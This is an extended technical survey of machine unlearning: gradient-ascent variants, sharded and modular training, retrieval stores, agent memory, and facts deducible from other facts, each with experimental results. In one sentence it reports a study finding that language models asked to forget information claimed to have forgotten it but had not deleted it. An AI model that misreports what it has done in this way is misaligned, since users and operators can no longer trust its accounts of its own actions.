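NPO is a restrained form of gradient ascent. Plain ascent keeps pushing down the probability of a text without limit, which can ruin the model. As *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) explains, NPO compares the changing model with a frozen copy of the original. If r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, NPO minimises

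(2/β) · log(1 + r^β).

The push on each text, relative to plain ascent, is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). It starts at 1 and shrinks as the probability falls. With Xue's setting of β = 0.1, the push is still 40% of its initial strength when the probability is a millionth of what it was. NPO therefore slows the damage but doesn't set a stopping point.

RMU changes the numbers inside the model instead of targeting its output directly. In the description that Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, it pushes a layer's activity on the forget set towards a random direction and holds the activity on other text close to its original values. Its loss is

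‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²,

where h is the layer's activity, h₀ is the original model's activity, u is the random direction, c sets how far to push and α sets how strongly to protect the retained text.

### Traced sets against random sets

Xue fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B on questions and answers that another model generated from 10,000 Wikipedia pages. For each of three contributors, Xue compared three forget sets: the lines traced to the contributor, all the records from pages the contributor co-authored, and as many randomly selected lines as in the first set.

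The table shows the results for NPO. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so unlearning should raise it for the forget set and leave it unchanged for the retained text. The last column gives the fraction of forget-set answers that the model could reconstruct from partial prompts.

| Contributor (share of training text) | Forget set | Perplexity, forget set | Perplexity, retained text | Answers extractable |
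|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.76 |
| InternetArchiveBot (35.9%) | Traced lines | 8.3 | 7.0 | 0.50 |
| | Traced pages | 8.3 | 7.5 | 0.64 |
| | Random lines | 8.1 | 7.5 | 0.05 |
| Fozuxilai (11.3%) | Traced lines | 7.3 | 6.3 | 0.88 |
| | Traced pages | 7.8 | 5.9 | 0.92 |
| | Random lines | 8.2 | 7.5 | 0.45 |
| Ohtashinichiro (5.4%) | Traced lines | 7.3 | 6.5 | 0.79 |
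| | Traced pages | 7.2 | 5.5 | 0.96 |
| | Random lines | 8.3 | 7.4 | 0.15 |

Traced sets did less damage to the retained text in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. Xue concludes that provenance reduces collateral damage for a similar amount of forgetting. However, some of the lower damage may reflect weaker unlearning. As the last column shows, between 50% and 96% of the traced answers remained extractable, against 5% to 45% of the random ones. For the two smaller contributors, perplexity on the forget set also rose less with traced sets.

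Under RMU, retained perplexity was slightly worse with traced sets in all six comparisons (4.8 to 5.2, against 4.7 to 4.8 for the other sets). RMU produced very little forgetting with any set, leaving 73% to 92% of the answers extractable. Xue attributes this to settings that suited neither the model nor the data, so the test is weak evidence about RMU in general.

Xue argues that traced sets contain text the model had memorised, citing a test that predicts whether a record was in the training data. After NPO, the test scored 0.61 to 0.83 on traced sets and 0.47 to 0.58 on random ones (0.5 is chance). But it scored only 0.51 before unlearning, so the signal Xue takes as memorisation seems to have appeared during unlearning.

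These are single runs with one random seed, one model and three contributors. The retained text also differs between conditions, because it is whatever falls outside each forget set. A second measure of damage, based on overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, showed no consistent advantage for traced sets. Lanyon and colleagues (2025) recommend repeating unlearning tests with several separately trained starting models, because the usual practice of using one can be misleading.

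Xue attributes the remaining extractable answers to the model absorbing knowledge beyond the boundaries of individual records. Several contributors may have supplied the same fact, and one record's influence is spread across the weights. Xue also accepts that stronger unlearning settings might have worked better. Some answers may also come from Qwen3's original training, which probably included much of Wikipedia, whereas OriginBlame tracked only the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the model again without each contributor's records would have shown how many answers remain extractable after a perfect deletion, and would have been practical for a model of this size.

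### When the exact text is known

A much larger test suggests that a better forget set wouldn't solve the problem by itself. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to stop models from reproducing songs and books. It counted a passage as extractable if a model, given 100 characters, would continue with exactly the next 100 at least once in a thousand attempts.

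The text of such works is hard to trace. One collection of training data had fragments of the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents, and the researchers found its lyrics in computer code and a review of a sandwich. Text from a work can also appear in data collected before its release. About a fifth of a recent song by The Weeknd matched text in an older collection, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

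Jha and colleagues built forget sets by searching large text collections for each work. They also tried using the exact passages that the test would later check, which no real operator would have. Each request covered 50 works. The table shows average results for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and UNDIAL trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions.

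| Source of the forget set | Method | Fall in extractable passages, requested works | Fall in extractable passages, other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| Exact test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% |
| Exact test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% |
| Exact test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% |

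With the same forget set, one method removed a tenth of the extractable passages and another removed nearly all of them. Whenever a method strongly suppressed the requested works, it also suppressed most of the other works, even when it was given the exact passages as input. UNDIAL might be good enough for a copyright holder who wants the lyrics to stop appearing, since it did little harm to the models' general abilities when given the exact passages. But retraining without 50 works would be unlikely to remove the lyrics of thousands of others, so these methods are doing something different from retraining.

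### Using attribution to imitate retraining

One problem with ascent methods is that they have no target for how hard a record should become to predict. Retraining without the record may make it much harder to predict, slightly harder, or no harder at all, depending on what the remaining data contain.

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the missing targets problem. Their solution is to predict the outputs of a retrained model and then train the existing model to match them:

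1. **Learn the effects.** Train many models on random subsets of the data. For each input x, fit a weight βᵢ(x) that estimates how much training record i adds to the model's output on x.
2. **Predict the target.** When someone asks for a deletion, subtract the deleted records' weights from the current output: target(x) = current output(x) − Σ βᵢ(x).
3. **Match it.** Fine-tune the model towards these targets on the forget set and a small sample of the remaining data.

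If a classifier's score for the right answer is 4.0 and the three deleted records contribute 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, the target is 3.3. Fine-tuning stops changing the score once it reaches 3.3, whereas gradient ascent would keep lowering it.

Tests of this on two image classifiers compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, a practical substitute for the formal definition of approximate unlearning. When the targets were a retrained model's real outputs, matching them took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while training from scratch needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. Predicted targets worked nearly as well as real ones.

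The weights must include each record's effect on other inputs. Using only a record's effect on itself was enough for randomly chosen forget sets, but it did worse when the deleted records were related, as they usually will be in real requests.

The comparison of computation leaves out the first step, which required retraining between 1,000 and 40,000 models in the experiments. That much retraining is reasonable for a small image classifier if it serves many unlearning requests, but impossible for a large language model. A faster estimate based on influence functions used a thousandth of the computation and gave worse but still useful results. Preparing in advance may be unavoidable. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that a method given only the model and the forget set can lack information that ordinary training discards.

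*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) used the same measure and forget sets as Georgiev and colleagues and found that ascent methods generally failed to match retrained models. It suggests that a central reason is that the forget set and the remaining data are statistically dependent, which would also explain the damage to other songs in Jha and colleagues' test.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of attribution for language models that takes less computation. It trains a classifier to predict which data owner an answer came from, then rewards the language model for answers the classifier does not attribute to the owner who withdrew. In one example, the original model's answer scored 0.9998 for that owner, a retrained model's answer scored 0.0061, and the nonsense "keen keen keen" scored 0.2824. The reward therefore favours the retrained model's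 answer, while an ascent method would favour the nonsense.

In Lu and colleagues' tests, this method balanced forgetting against general usefulness better than existing unlearning methods. But the classifier measures only what an answer resembles, not what caused it. If the newspaper article had also taught the model where Reyes works, the classifier might still attribute a correct answer to the newsletter's owner.

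### Rewording the question

After unlearning, a model can match a retrained one on the questions used for unlearning but differ on others. Yang and Yeung (2026) tested this in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, using invented facts and 45 combinations of small language model and random seed. For each combination, they also trained a reference model on the same data without the facts to be forgotten.

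Many unlearned models looked close to the reference on the phrasings used in training. But on paraphrases used in neither training nor unlearning, their loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was 2.82 lower than for facts never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. Two reference models trained separately usually differed by less than 0.93, so random variation can't explain the gap.

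Yang and Yeung then compared each model's loss on the facts it was meant to forget with its loss on similar facts it had never seen. This test rejected 77% to 87% of the models produced by methods that act on the loss, including NPO and gradient ascent, but accepted the reference model in 43 of 45 cases. Methods that edited the weights more directly did make models forget the facts across phrasings, but they damaged other knowledge. The experiment used models with at most 1.7 billion weights and only four facts to forget in each case.

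*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) found a similar effect in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Unlearned models got some forgotten questions wrong in their original form, but answered 25% of those questions correctly in every reordering of the options, compared with 6% for a retrained model.

Passing such tests does not prove removal either. Yang and Yeung built a model that kept the facts and only lowered the output scores of the answers it was supposed to forget. It passed their full set of output tests in 12 of 45 cases. The tests also do not check whether the model can deduce a removed fact from others it retains, a separate problem that *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses.

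### Rounding the weights

Developers often compress a model before using it by rounding its weights to a small number of allowed values, which is called quantisation. With four bits per weight there are only 16 values. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the rule for evenly spaced values a distance Δ apart:

Q(w) = Δ · round((w − w_min)/Δ) + w_min.

If Δ is 0.1 and the lowest value is 0, a weight that unlearning moves from 0.52 to 0.53 still rounds to 0.5. When this happens to most weights, the compressed unlearned model is almost the same as the compressed original.

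*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning typically changes each weight by about 0.000001 in a model with 8 billion weights, while the values available at four bits are about 0.00084 apart. If the weights lie at random between the rounding boundaries, only about one in 840 would round to a different value after unlearning. In the paper's tests, forgotten knowledge returned after rounding to four bits with every method that spread its changes across the weights by gradient updates, though the measured recovery was small, at 0.06 to 0.07.

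Other results show that compression doesn't always restore forgotten knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at four or eight bits on MUSE and WMDP for its own method, which alters the model's internal representations. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression raised the score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles from about 19 to 29, but lowered the equivalent score for books.

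Recovering knowledge by rounding the weights is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in them, since rounding adds no information about the deleted data. Failure to recover it is much weaker evidence that it was removed, because the unlearning method may only have changed some weights by more than the rounding interval.

### Relearning and filtered training

Researchers also measure how quickly a model regains supposedly forgotten knowledge when trained on a little of the deleted material or on related text. *BLADE* (2026) had the best score of eight methods on one version of TOFU, at 0.97 out of 1, but it did worse after one further pass over the forget set. This result is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that had never seen the data would also learn something from that pass.

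Lee and colleagues supplied the missing comparison. They trained one model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then trained the first model to match the second's outputs in both languages until those outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they next trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only from the English model's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did.

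Matching the outputs of a model that never had the data therefore left something useful in the weights. This is a serious objection to using Attribute-to-Delete to meet the retraining standard, because the method works by matching outputs. The objection is weaker if outsiders can use the model only through its answers and nobody will train it further. The evidence also comes from removing an entire language, and removing only a few records may leave a smaller difference.

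*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Most of the variation in a model's internal activity lies along a few directions. Unlearning mainly changes these and leaves the many minor ones almost untouched, but further training quickly restores the main ones.

Starting again from random weights avoids this. Lee and colleagues first suppressed Korean with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a fresh model to imitate the suppressed one. The fresh model relearned Korean far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. They also developed UNDO, a version that needs less compute. It partly scrambles the suppressed model's weights, then trains the scrambled model to recover the suppressed model's behaviour. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch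 on perfectly filtered data.

UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, a large advantage when nobody has recorded which documents contain the unwanted material. But it still took 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining. A developer with a record like OriginBlame's already has the labels for requests about an author, so UNDO's remaining advantage over retraining is that it saves 20% to 40% of the computation.

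## Experiments on systems built so that data can be withdrawn

UNDO needs most of the computation that retraining would because it starts from a model trained on all the records together. Developers can avoid this by separating the data from the start, so that each record affects only a known part of the system. An operator can then withdraw a record by replacing or removing that part. The separation usually makes the system less accurate, slower or larger, and most designs still have a shared part from which nobody can withdraw anything.

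### Separate models for separate data

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. **Shard.** Divide the training data at random into S parts, called shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. **Isolate.** Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of updates between models.
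3. **Slice.** Feed each model its shard in R slices, and save the weights before adding each new slice.
4. **Aggregate.** Answer questions by combining the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote.

To delete a record, the operator finds the one model trained on it, loads the weights saved before the slice containing the record, and retrains from there without it. Nothing else needs retraining, because the other models never used the record and the vote that combines the models' outputs has no trained weights. Deletion is therefore exact, except when deletion requests depend on what the models have revealed, as in Gupta and colleagues' counterexample.

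With a million records split into 10 shards, each model trains on 100,000 records. Deleting one record means retraining one model on the other 99,999, about a tenth of the 999,999 that full retraining would use. Dividing each shard into ten slices reduces the average amount of retraining by another 30%, to the equivalent of about 70,000 records, because a record in a late slice affects only the end of training. The average reduction from slicing can't exceed a third, however many slices there are.

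The advantage shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If the operator handles K requests together, the expected number of records to retrain on is

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

In the example, this is about 651,000 for ten requests and 958,000 for thirty, since by then nearly every shard contains a deleted record. More shards would help, but each model would have less to learn from. Bourtoule and colleagues measured the trade-off with 20 shards of 50 slices:

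| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 8 | 4.63 | Under 2 points |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 18 | 2.45 | Under 2 points |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. Splitting the data lowers accuracy most when there are many categories and few examples of each. Every model must also process every question, so ten full-size models need about ten times the computation of one.

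Starting from a model already trained on public data recovers much of the accuracy lost to sharding. When Bourtoule and colleagues took an ImageNet model and trained ten copies of it on shards of a smaller image collection, top-1 accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1. But all ten copies start from the same ImageNet model, and SISA cannot withdraw an ImageNet photograph from it. A language model built this way would have the same limitation, and most of its training data would probably be in the shared model.

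### Replaying a logged training run

An operator with a single model can go back to the point where a record entered training and repeat every later step without it. DeltaGrad estimates most of the gradients in such a replay. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that recomputes all of them and aims to match the resulting weights bit for bit.

During the original run, the software logs the order of the records in each small batch, the random seed, the step size and when the weights changed. It also saves occasional copies of the weights and of the optimiser's running averages. To delete a record, it loads the last copy made before that record first appeared and repeats the run from there. It replaces the record with a dummy text that has no influence, so the remaining records keep their positions and random numbers.

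Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the records used to train Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, and 400 of the 4,000 questions about invented authors used to train Llama 3.2 1B. In both tests, replaying the training without the deleted records produced exactly the same weights as a second run of largely the same code, which skipped those records but still had them in its files. The match shows that the replay is repeatable and no longer needs the deleted text. Ordinary retraining would close the gaps that the deleted records leave in the batches, and when Abdullah X tried this on a smaller model, the weights came out different. Both methods produce a model trained without the records, so an operator has to say in advance which result counts.

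The replay saves little time unless the deleted records came late in training. If m records are at random positions in a single pass through the data, the replay must repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, which is 50% for one record and 95% for twenty. The replay for the 2.8-billion-weight model took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run. The Llama run made five passes, so deleting even one record would have required repeating at least 80% of it. The log took only 4 megabytes for the larger model, but each copy of the weights and optimiser state took 11 gigabytes.

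The log covers only this additional training. Both models had already learned from far larger collections, and the replay can't remove anything they learned then. The Pythia test, for example, used text from Wikipedia, which was also in Pythia's original training data.

Exact weights also provide little information about what the model can still output. Llama's scores on the 400 deleted questions were almost the same before and after the deletion. The training steps were very small, and Abdullah X had not tested the model's knowledge beforehand, so it may hardly have learned those facts.

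### Data that the model only consults

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on text and code with few legal restrictions. They put riskier material that its owners may want back, such as news and copyrighted books, in a datastore that the model uses to predict text but not in training.

Ordinary RAG closed 27% of the gap with a model trained on unrestricted data. A more direct method closed 91%. For each token in the datastore, it saves a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the text before that token. At answer time, the software finds the saved vectors closest to the current text, looks up which tokens followed them, and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

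P = λ · P(model) + (1 − λ) · P(datastore).

The table gives perplexity, where lower is better. Pythia is the comparison model, here in a version with 1.4 billion weights:

| Test text | SILO without datastore | SILO with datastore | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

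The average makes the results look better than they are, because large gains on news and private records offset a large remaining gap on books. Each test also used a datastore of the same kind of text as the test itself, which assumes that the operator knows what people will ask about. Predictions were considerably slower. A full datastore held up to a billion vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or about 4 terabytes at two bytes per number without compression.

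To test withdrawal, Min and colleagues measured how well SILO predicted each Harry Potter book with the other six in the datastore. Average perplexity rose from 12.9 to 16.5 when they removed those six books, close to the 17.4 of the model with no datastore. Each datastore entry can be traced to its source, but what the model learned in training cannot. The model also produces the vectors used to search the datastore. It can contain restricted text if its training data quoted some. Code made up 59% of this version's training collection, and Jha and colleagues found song lyrics in computer code.

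When a model keeps facts in an external database, deleting an entry may not stop the model from giving that fact in an answer, even if its weights don't contain the fact. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) examined models of this kind. Some deleted facts still came back in the answers, almost entirely because the search found similar entries that remained in the database. An operator who wants a fact gone would have to find and delete those entries too.

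### Modules that owners can take back

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a model from which data can be withdrawn by deleting part of the model itself. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a network in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of several sub-networks called experts. The researchers first trained a model with 7 billion weights on public web text. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes everything in it and trains one new expert on private data alongside the frozen public expert. The owner then hands over the new expert with a router entry, a vector that helps the router send suitable text to that expert. To withdraw the data, the operator deletes the expert and its router entry.

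Shi and colleagues simulated the owners with separate datasets. These are average benchmark scores with public text, mathematics, educational text and code:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, without joint tuning of the router | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with joint tuning | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

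The model built from separately held data scored 3.7 points lower than a model trained on all the data together, though the latter also used twice the computation. Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41% over the public model, but the averages in their table imply 30%. The full version, with seven data owners, also needs more computation to produce answers, since it uses 20 billion of its 37 billion weights for each token, while the public model has 7 billion weights in total. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

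No owner's data can reach the public expert or the other frozen layers, but the router is less well separated. For joint tuning, each owner picks public documents that resemble their private data, and the operator adjusts all the router entries together on those documents. When an owner leaves, their entry is removed, but their choice of documents has already affected the other entries. Skipping the joint tuning avoids this but lowers performance by 1.1 points. Withdrawing a single document, such as the newsletter about Dana Reyes, takes more computation because its owner would have to train the expert again, and the original training used 50 billion tokens.

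Owners who share an expert also expose some of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether any of ten attempts per document nearly reproduced the original text. This happened for 0.7% of the documents with FlexOlmo, 1.6% with a model trained on the mathematics alone, and 0.1% with the public model.

Two designs build on FlexOlmo. *FlexMoRE* (2026) lets owners supply much smaller experts, which contain only a compact set of changes to the public one. In FlexOlmo, the router entries start out as the average vector of the owner's private documents. *MetaMoE* (2026) mixes public documents into that average to hide the private part. With N private and m public documents, the private share is N/(N + m), so one public document for every hundred private ones would leave the average 99% private.

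### Steering labelled data into chosen weights

*Gradient Routing* (2024) keeps a single model but controls which weights each document can change. During training, the software multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the document's label. For a document labelled as virology, the mask can be 1 for a small reserved group of weights and 0 for the rest, so that the document can change only the reserved group. The developer can delete that group after training.

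Labels are never complete, so *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a version called SGTM with some labels missing. Its results got only slightly worse with up to 20% of the unwanted data unlabelled. Once the reserved weights had specialised in the subject, unlabelled documents about it mostly changed those weights too. The separation was weaker in the other weights, which ordinary documents changed only slightly more than unwanted ones did.

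Deletion here is inexact because some unwanted documents change the remaining weights directly. Also, if the remaining weights learn while the reserved ones are active, what they learn from ordinary documents depends partly on what the reserved weights contain. FlexOlmo avoids both problems by freezing its shared part. Steering by subject is also too coarse for most individual requests. A developer can remove virology this way, but can remove the newsletter only if someone reserved weights for it before training.

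### Following one document through a retrieval system

A document store looks like the simplest place to delete something, because nobody has to retrain a model. But the software makes many things from each document. If the newsletter enters an assistant's store, the operator may later have to find all of these:

| Derived item | Example | What withdrawal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Text chunks | The paragraph that mentions Reyes | Deleting every chunk of the document |
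| Embeddings | A vector that represents the paragraph's meaning | Deleting it from the database, its files and backups |
| Index entries | Links between that vector and similar ones | Rebuilding the links |
| Summaries | An overview of Harlow Foods from several documents | Writing it again from the remaining documents |
| Knowledge graph | "Reyes works for Harlow Foods" | Deleting the fact if no other document states it |
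| Cached answers | A saved reply about Reyes's employer | Deleting each reply that used the newsletter |
| Agent memories | A note that Reyes is the user's contact at Harlow | Deleting the note and any later notes based on it |

Many databases of embeddings use a type of index called HNSW, which links each vector to similar ones so that a search can move from neighbour to neighbour. They often delete a vector by marking it as deleted and hiding it from searches. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that someone can still reconstruct embeddings deleted this way.

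Even erasing the vector completely wouldn't repair the links. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) explains that the index built its links while the newsletter was present, and deletion doesn't rebuild them as they would have been without it. A later search can therefore take a different route and return different documents, even though it never returns the newsletter. *Ghost Echoes* tests whether deletion is complete by applying the retraining standard statistically to search results.

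*Lightfoot* (2026) meets a similar standard for a knowledge graph. It stores each fact with the set of chunks that state it, so "Reyes works for Harlow Foods" stays until the newsletter, the programme and the article have all been deleted. This implements the formula n + p + a. *Lightfoot* proves that deleting a document leaves the same store as indexing the remaining documents from scratch, and an automatic test compares the two. The software also computes embeddings in batches of a fixed shape, so that the vector for one name can't depend on the other names in its batch.

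The proof requires that no language model combine several chunks into one stored record. Two popular systems, LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG, violate this condition when they write a merged description of a person or company. The description depends on every chunk that went into it and on the order of merging, so a single chunk's contribution can't be deleted separately.

*Lightfoot* also clears derived data from its caches, including saved extractions, passages, name vectors, log lines that cite the withdrawn document, and topic summaries that covered it. It does not clear the cached decisions of an optional language-model judge, which was off in all the reported tests. The guarantee does not cover the model that writes the answers, which may still name Reyes's employer based on its training.

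### Memories written from memories

Assistants with long-term memory pose a harder problem, because a language model writes most of what they store. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes systems such as mem0, which show the model new messages together with related old memories and have it write new memories from both. In one test on long conversations, 2,795 messages led to 967 such memories. Deleting a message leaves the memories derived from it in place, and version 2.2.1 of mem0 also copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

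The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that most work on forgetting in these systems relies on decay, which makes old memories less likely to come up but leaves them in the store. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that language models asked to forget information failed to delete it, even when they claimed to have forgotten it.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured how often an agent could still give deleted information when a summary containing it survived. They gave the agent an invented secret code, built a summary by joining its stored messages word for word, deleted the original message and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-7B gave the code in about two-thirds of cases, while a matched control agent that had never received it always failed. The true rate may be higher, because the prompt told the model to put its answer in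 one field and the scoring program read another.

In another test, the full code was nowhere in memory, but its three parts remained in separate records and a public rule described how to join them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. Deleting or rebuilding every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message reduced recovery to zero in the settings tested. Deletion propagation therefore works on agent memory when the record of sources is complete, as it was here by design.

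Model-written summaries can also keep the exact words of the original text. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compared five ways of deleting planted text from an agent's memory. Xu and colleagues report that when the operator deleted only the original text, the score for what attackers could still extract word for word was 0.20 with Gemma and 0.22 with GPT-4o mini.

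### When other messages imply the secret

Ohrimenko's remedy, DellM, keeps a provenance graph of how messages depend on one another and uses it to decide what else to delete. Ohrimenko reports a high deletion rate with little loss of usefulness. But such a graph can't find messages that imply the secret without being derived from it.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested forgetting with 456 invented secrets in conversations that averaged 2,893 messages. In one kind of case, a contract, a company filing and dinner records together link a firm to its owner's spouse. Each secret followed from about 16 different minimal sets of messages, which are witnesses in the database sense. Forgetting a secret requires deleting every message that states it and at least one message from each witness.

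The table shows how often a model recovered the secret from the simplest of the five memory designs, which stores messages word for word. The ranges cover four models:

| Messages deleted | Recovered through the system's own search | Recovered when shown all surviving evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Those that state the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| Also ten that a search ranked highest | 19–23% | 59–62% |
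| Also ten that a model chose from the search results | 8–11% | 41–46% |

Across all five designs, the last column ranged from 85% to 99% after the smallest deletion and from 39% to 76% after the model had chosen ten more messages. An assistant that can no longer answer may still hold enough evidence for someone else to work out the secret. This test is demanding because the researchers picked out the surviving evidence for the model. They also gave every secret plenty of evidence, so the rates may be lower in ordinary conversations.

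Ten deletions were more than enough in principle, since three would have broken every witness for the average secret and five would have done so for any secret. But the right records were hard to find, because a search looks for messages that resemble the request, and the dinner records don't resemble a request about the contract. With the third method, secrets that depended on such chains of relationships could still be recovered from surviving evidence 67% to 73% of the time. The rate was only 1% to 18% for secrets that depended on combining several values, where losing any one value is enough to prevent recovery.

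### Whether execution history helps memory

Agents that use tools can also keep an execution history, a record of each call, its inputs and its results. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, tested whether this history helps an agent find what it needs. They wrote 2,000 questions about 1,207 synthetic sessions and measured how often a search returned all the evidence for an answer within 2,048 tokens:

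| Search method | All evidence found |
|---|---|
| Fixed windows of 512 tokens | 53.7% |
| Pieces that match the inputs and outputs of tool calls | 72.8% |
| The same pieces, ranked again using links between calls | 77.3% |

Dividing the history at its natural boundaries helped far more than the links did. Some of that gain comes from leaving out ordinary messages, which never contained the evidence in this test. Smaller windows narrowed the gap, but even the best size scored 12 points lower. The links added 11.8 points on questions that required several facts and made no detectable difference on questions about a single event.

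The effect on answers was less certain. Among 315 questions that involved related events or several facts, the share of correct answers rose from 71.8% with fixed windows to 77.8% with the full method (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0 to 12.1 points).

Some of the most useful links connect a tool's output to a later call that contains the same file name, web address or other identifier. Removing these links from the graph eliminated the improvement in ranking. An operator could also follow them from a withdrawn file to the calls that used it. Wang and colleagues did not test deletion, and links that depend on exact matches would miss cases where an agent read the file and later described its contents in different words.

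## Experiments in which knowledge has no single source record

An operator who follows links from a withdrawn file to the calls that used it can find only what came from that file. Some of what a model knows has no single source file. It may follow from facts in other records, or emerge from thousands of observations that each reveal almost nothing. A model can also pick up traits from text that never mentions them. In these cases, an operator can have a complete list of training records and still not know which to delete.

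### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a model has learned four facts about an invented family:

| Token | Fact |
|---|---|
| t | Camila's child is Wyatt |
| h | Camila's husband is Xavier |
| w | Xavier's wife is Camila |
| d | Wyatt's father is Xavier |

Someone asks the developer to remove t. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use this family to show why removing t alone is not enough. One of their rules makes Wyatt Camila's child if her husband is his father. (The rule ignores stepchildren.) If h and w also imply each other, the label on the target fact is

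t + (h + w)d = t + hd + wd.

Deleting t leaves hd + wd, so the fact is still deducible. The developer must also delete either d, or both h and w. A database that stored the facts and rules explicitly would find both options with a recursive query. It would also show that one option removes the identity of Wyatt's father and the other removes the marriage.

Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned when the rules cannot derive it from the remaining facts. They trained four language models, with up to 8 billion weights, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They tried four methods of unlearning 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Recall was the share of a minimal set of deletions that the method achieved, using whichever minimal set gave the highest figure. Accuracy was the share of all other facts that the model kept.

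No method reached 80% on both measures. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2, which lost 23% of the other facts in reaching 80% recall. At any recall below 100%, the fact can still be deduced, because any set of deletions that blocks the deduction contains a complete minimal set. However, the benchmark may require too many deletions, because two of its ten rules about children would make a son-in-law or daughter-in-law someone's child.

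*Making LLMs Truly Forget* tests a remedy on newer models, with 100 facts about Harry Potter characters as targets. Its software prompts the model to find chains of facts that link the two names in a target, and discards chains that don't support the target. It then finds a minimum cut, which is the set of facts that would break every chain if removed and in which the model has the least total confidence. If the confidence is 0.9 for d, 0.6 for h and 0.7 for w, the cut is d, because the alternative is to remove both h and w, which total 1.3.

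These are the results with NPO, the restrained form of gradient ascent. A chain score of 1 means that every supporting chain tested was broken:

| Facts to unlearn | Chain score, Qwen3.5-27B | Nearby answers unchanged | Chain score, Gemma 4 31B | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.79 | 89% | 0.57 | 90% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.97 | 65% | 1.00 | 0% |
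| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.93 | 78% | 0.70 | 90% |

The perfect score for Gemma is worthless because the same model also scored zero on a general reasoning test. The minimum cut is a better compromise, but its scores are averages over chains, and one intact chain is enough to deduce the target. The score also counts a chain as broken if the model gets one of the chain's facts wrong in a multiple-choice question, without testing whether the model can still deduce the target. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

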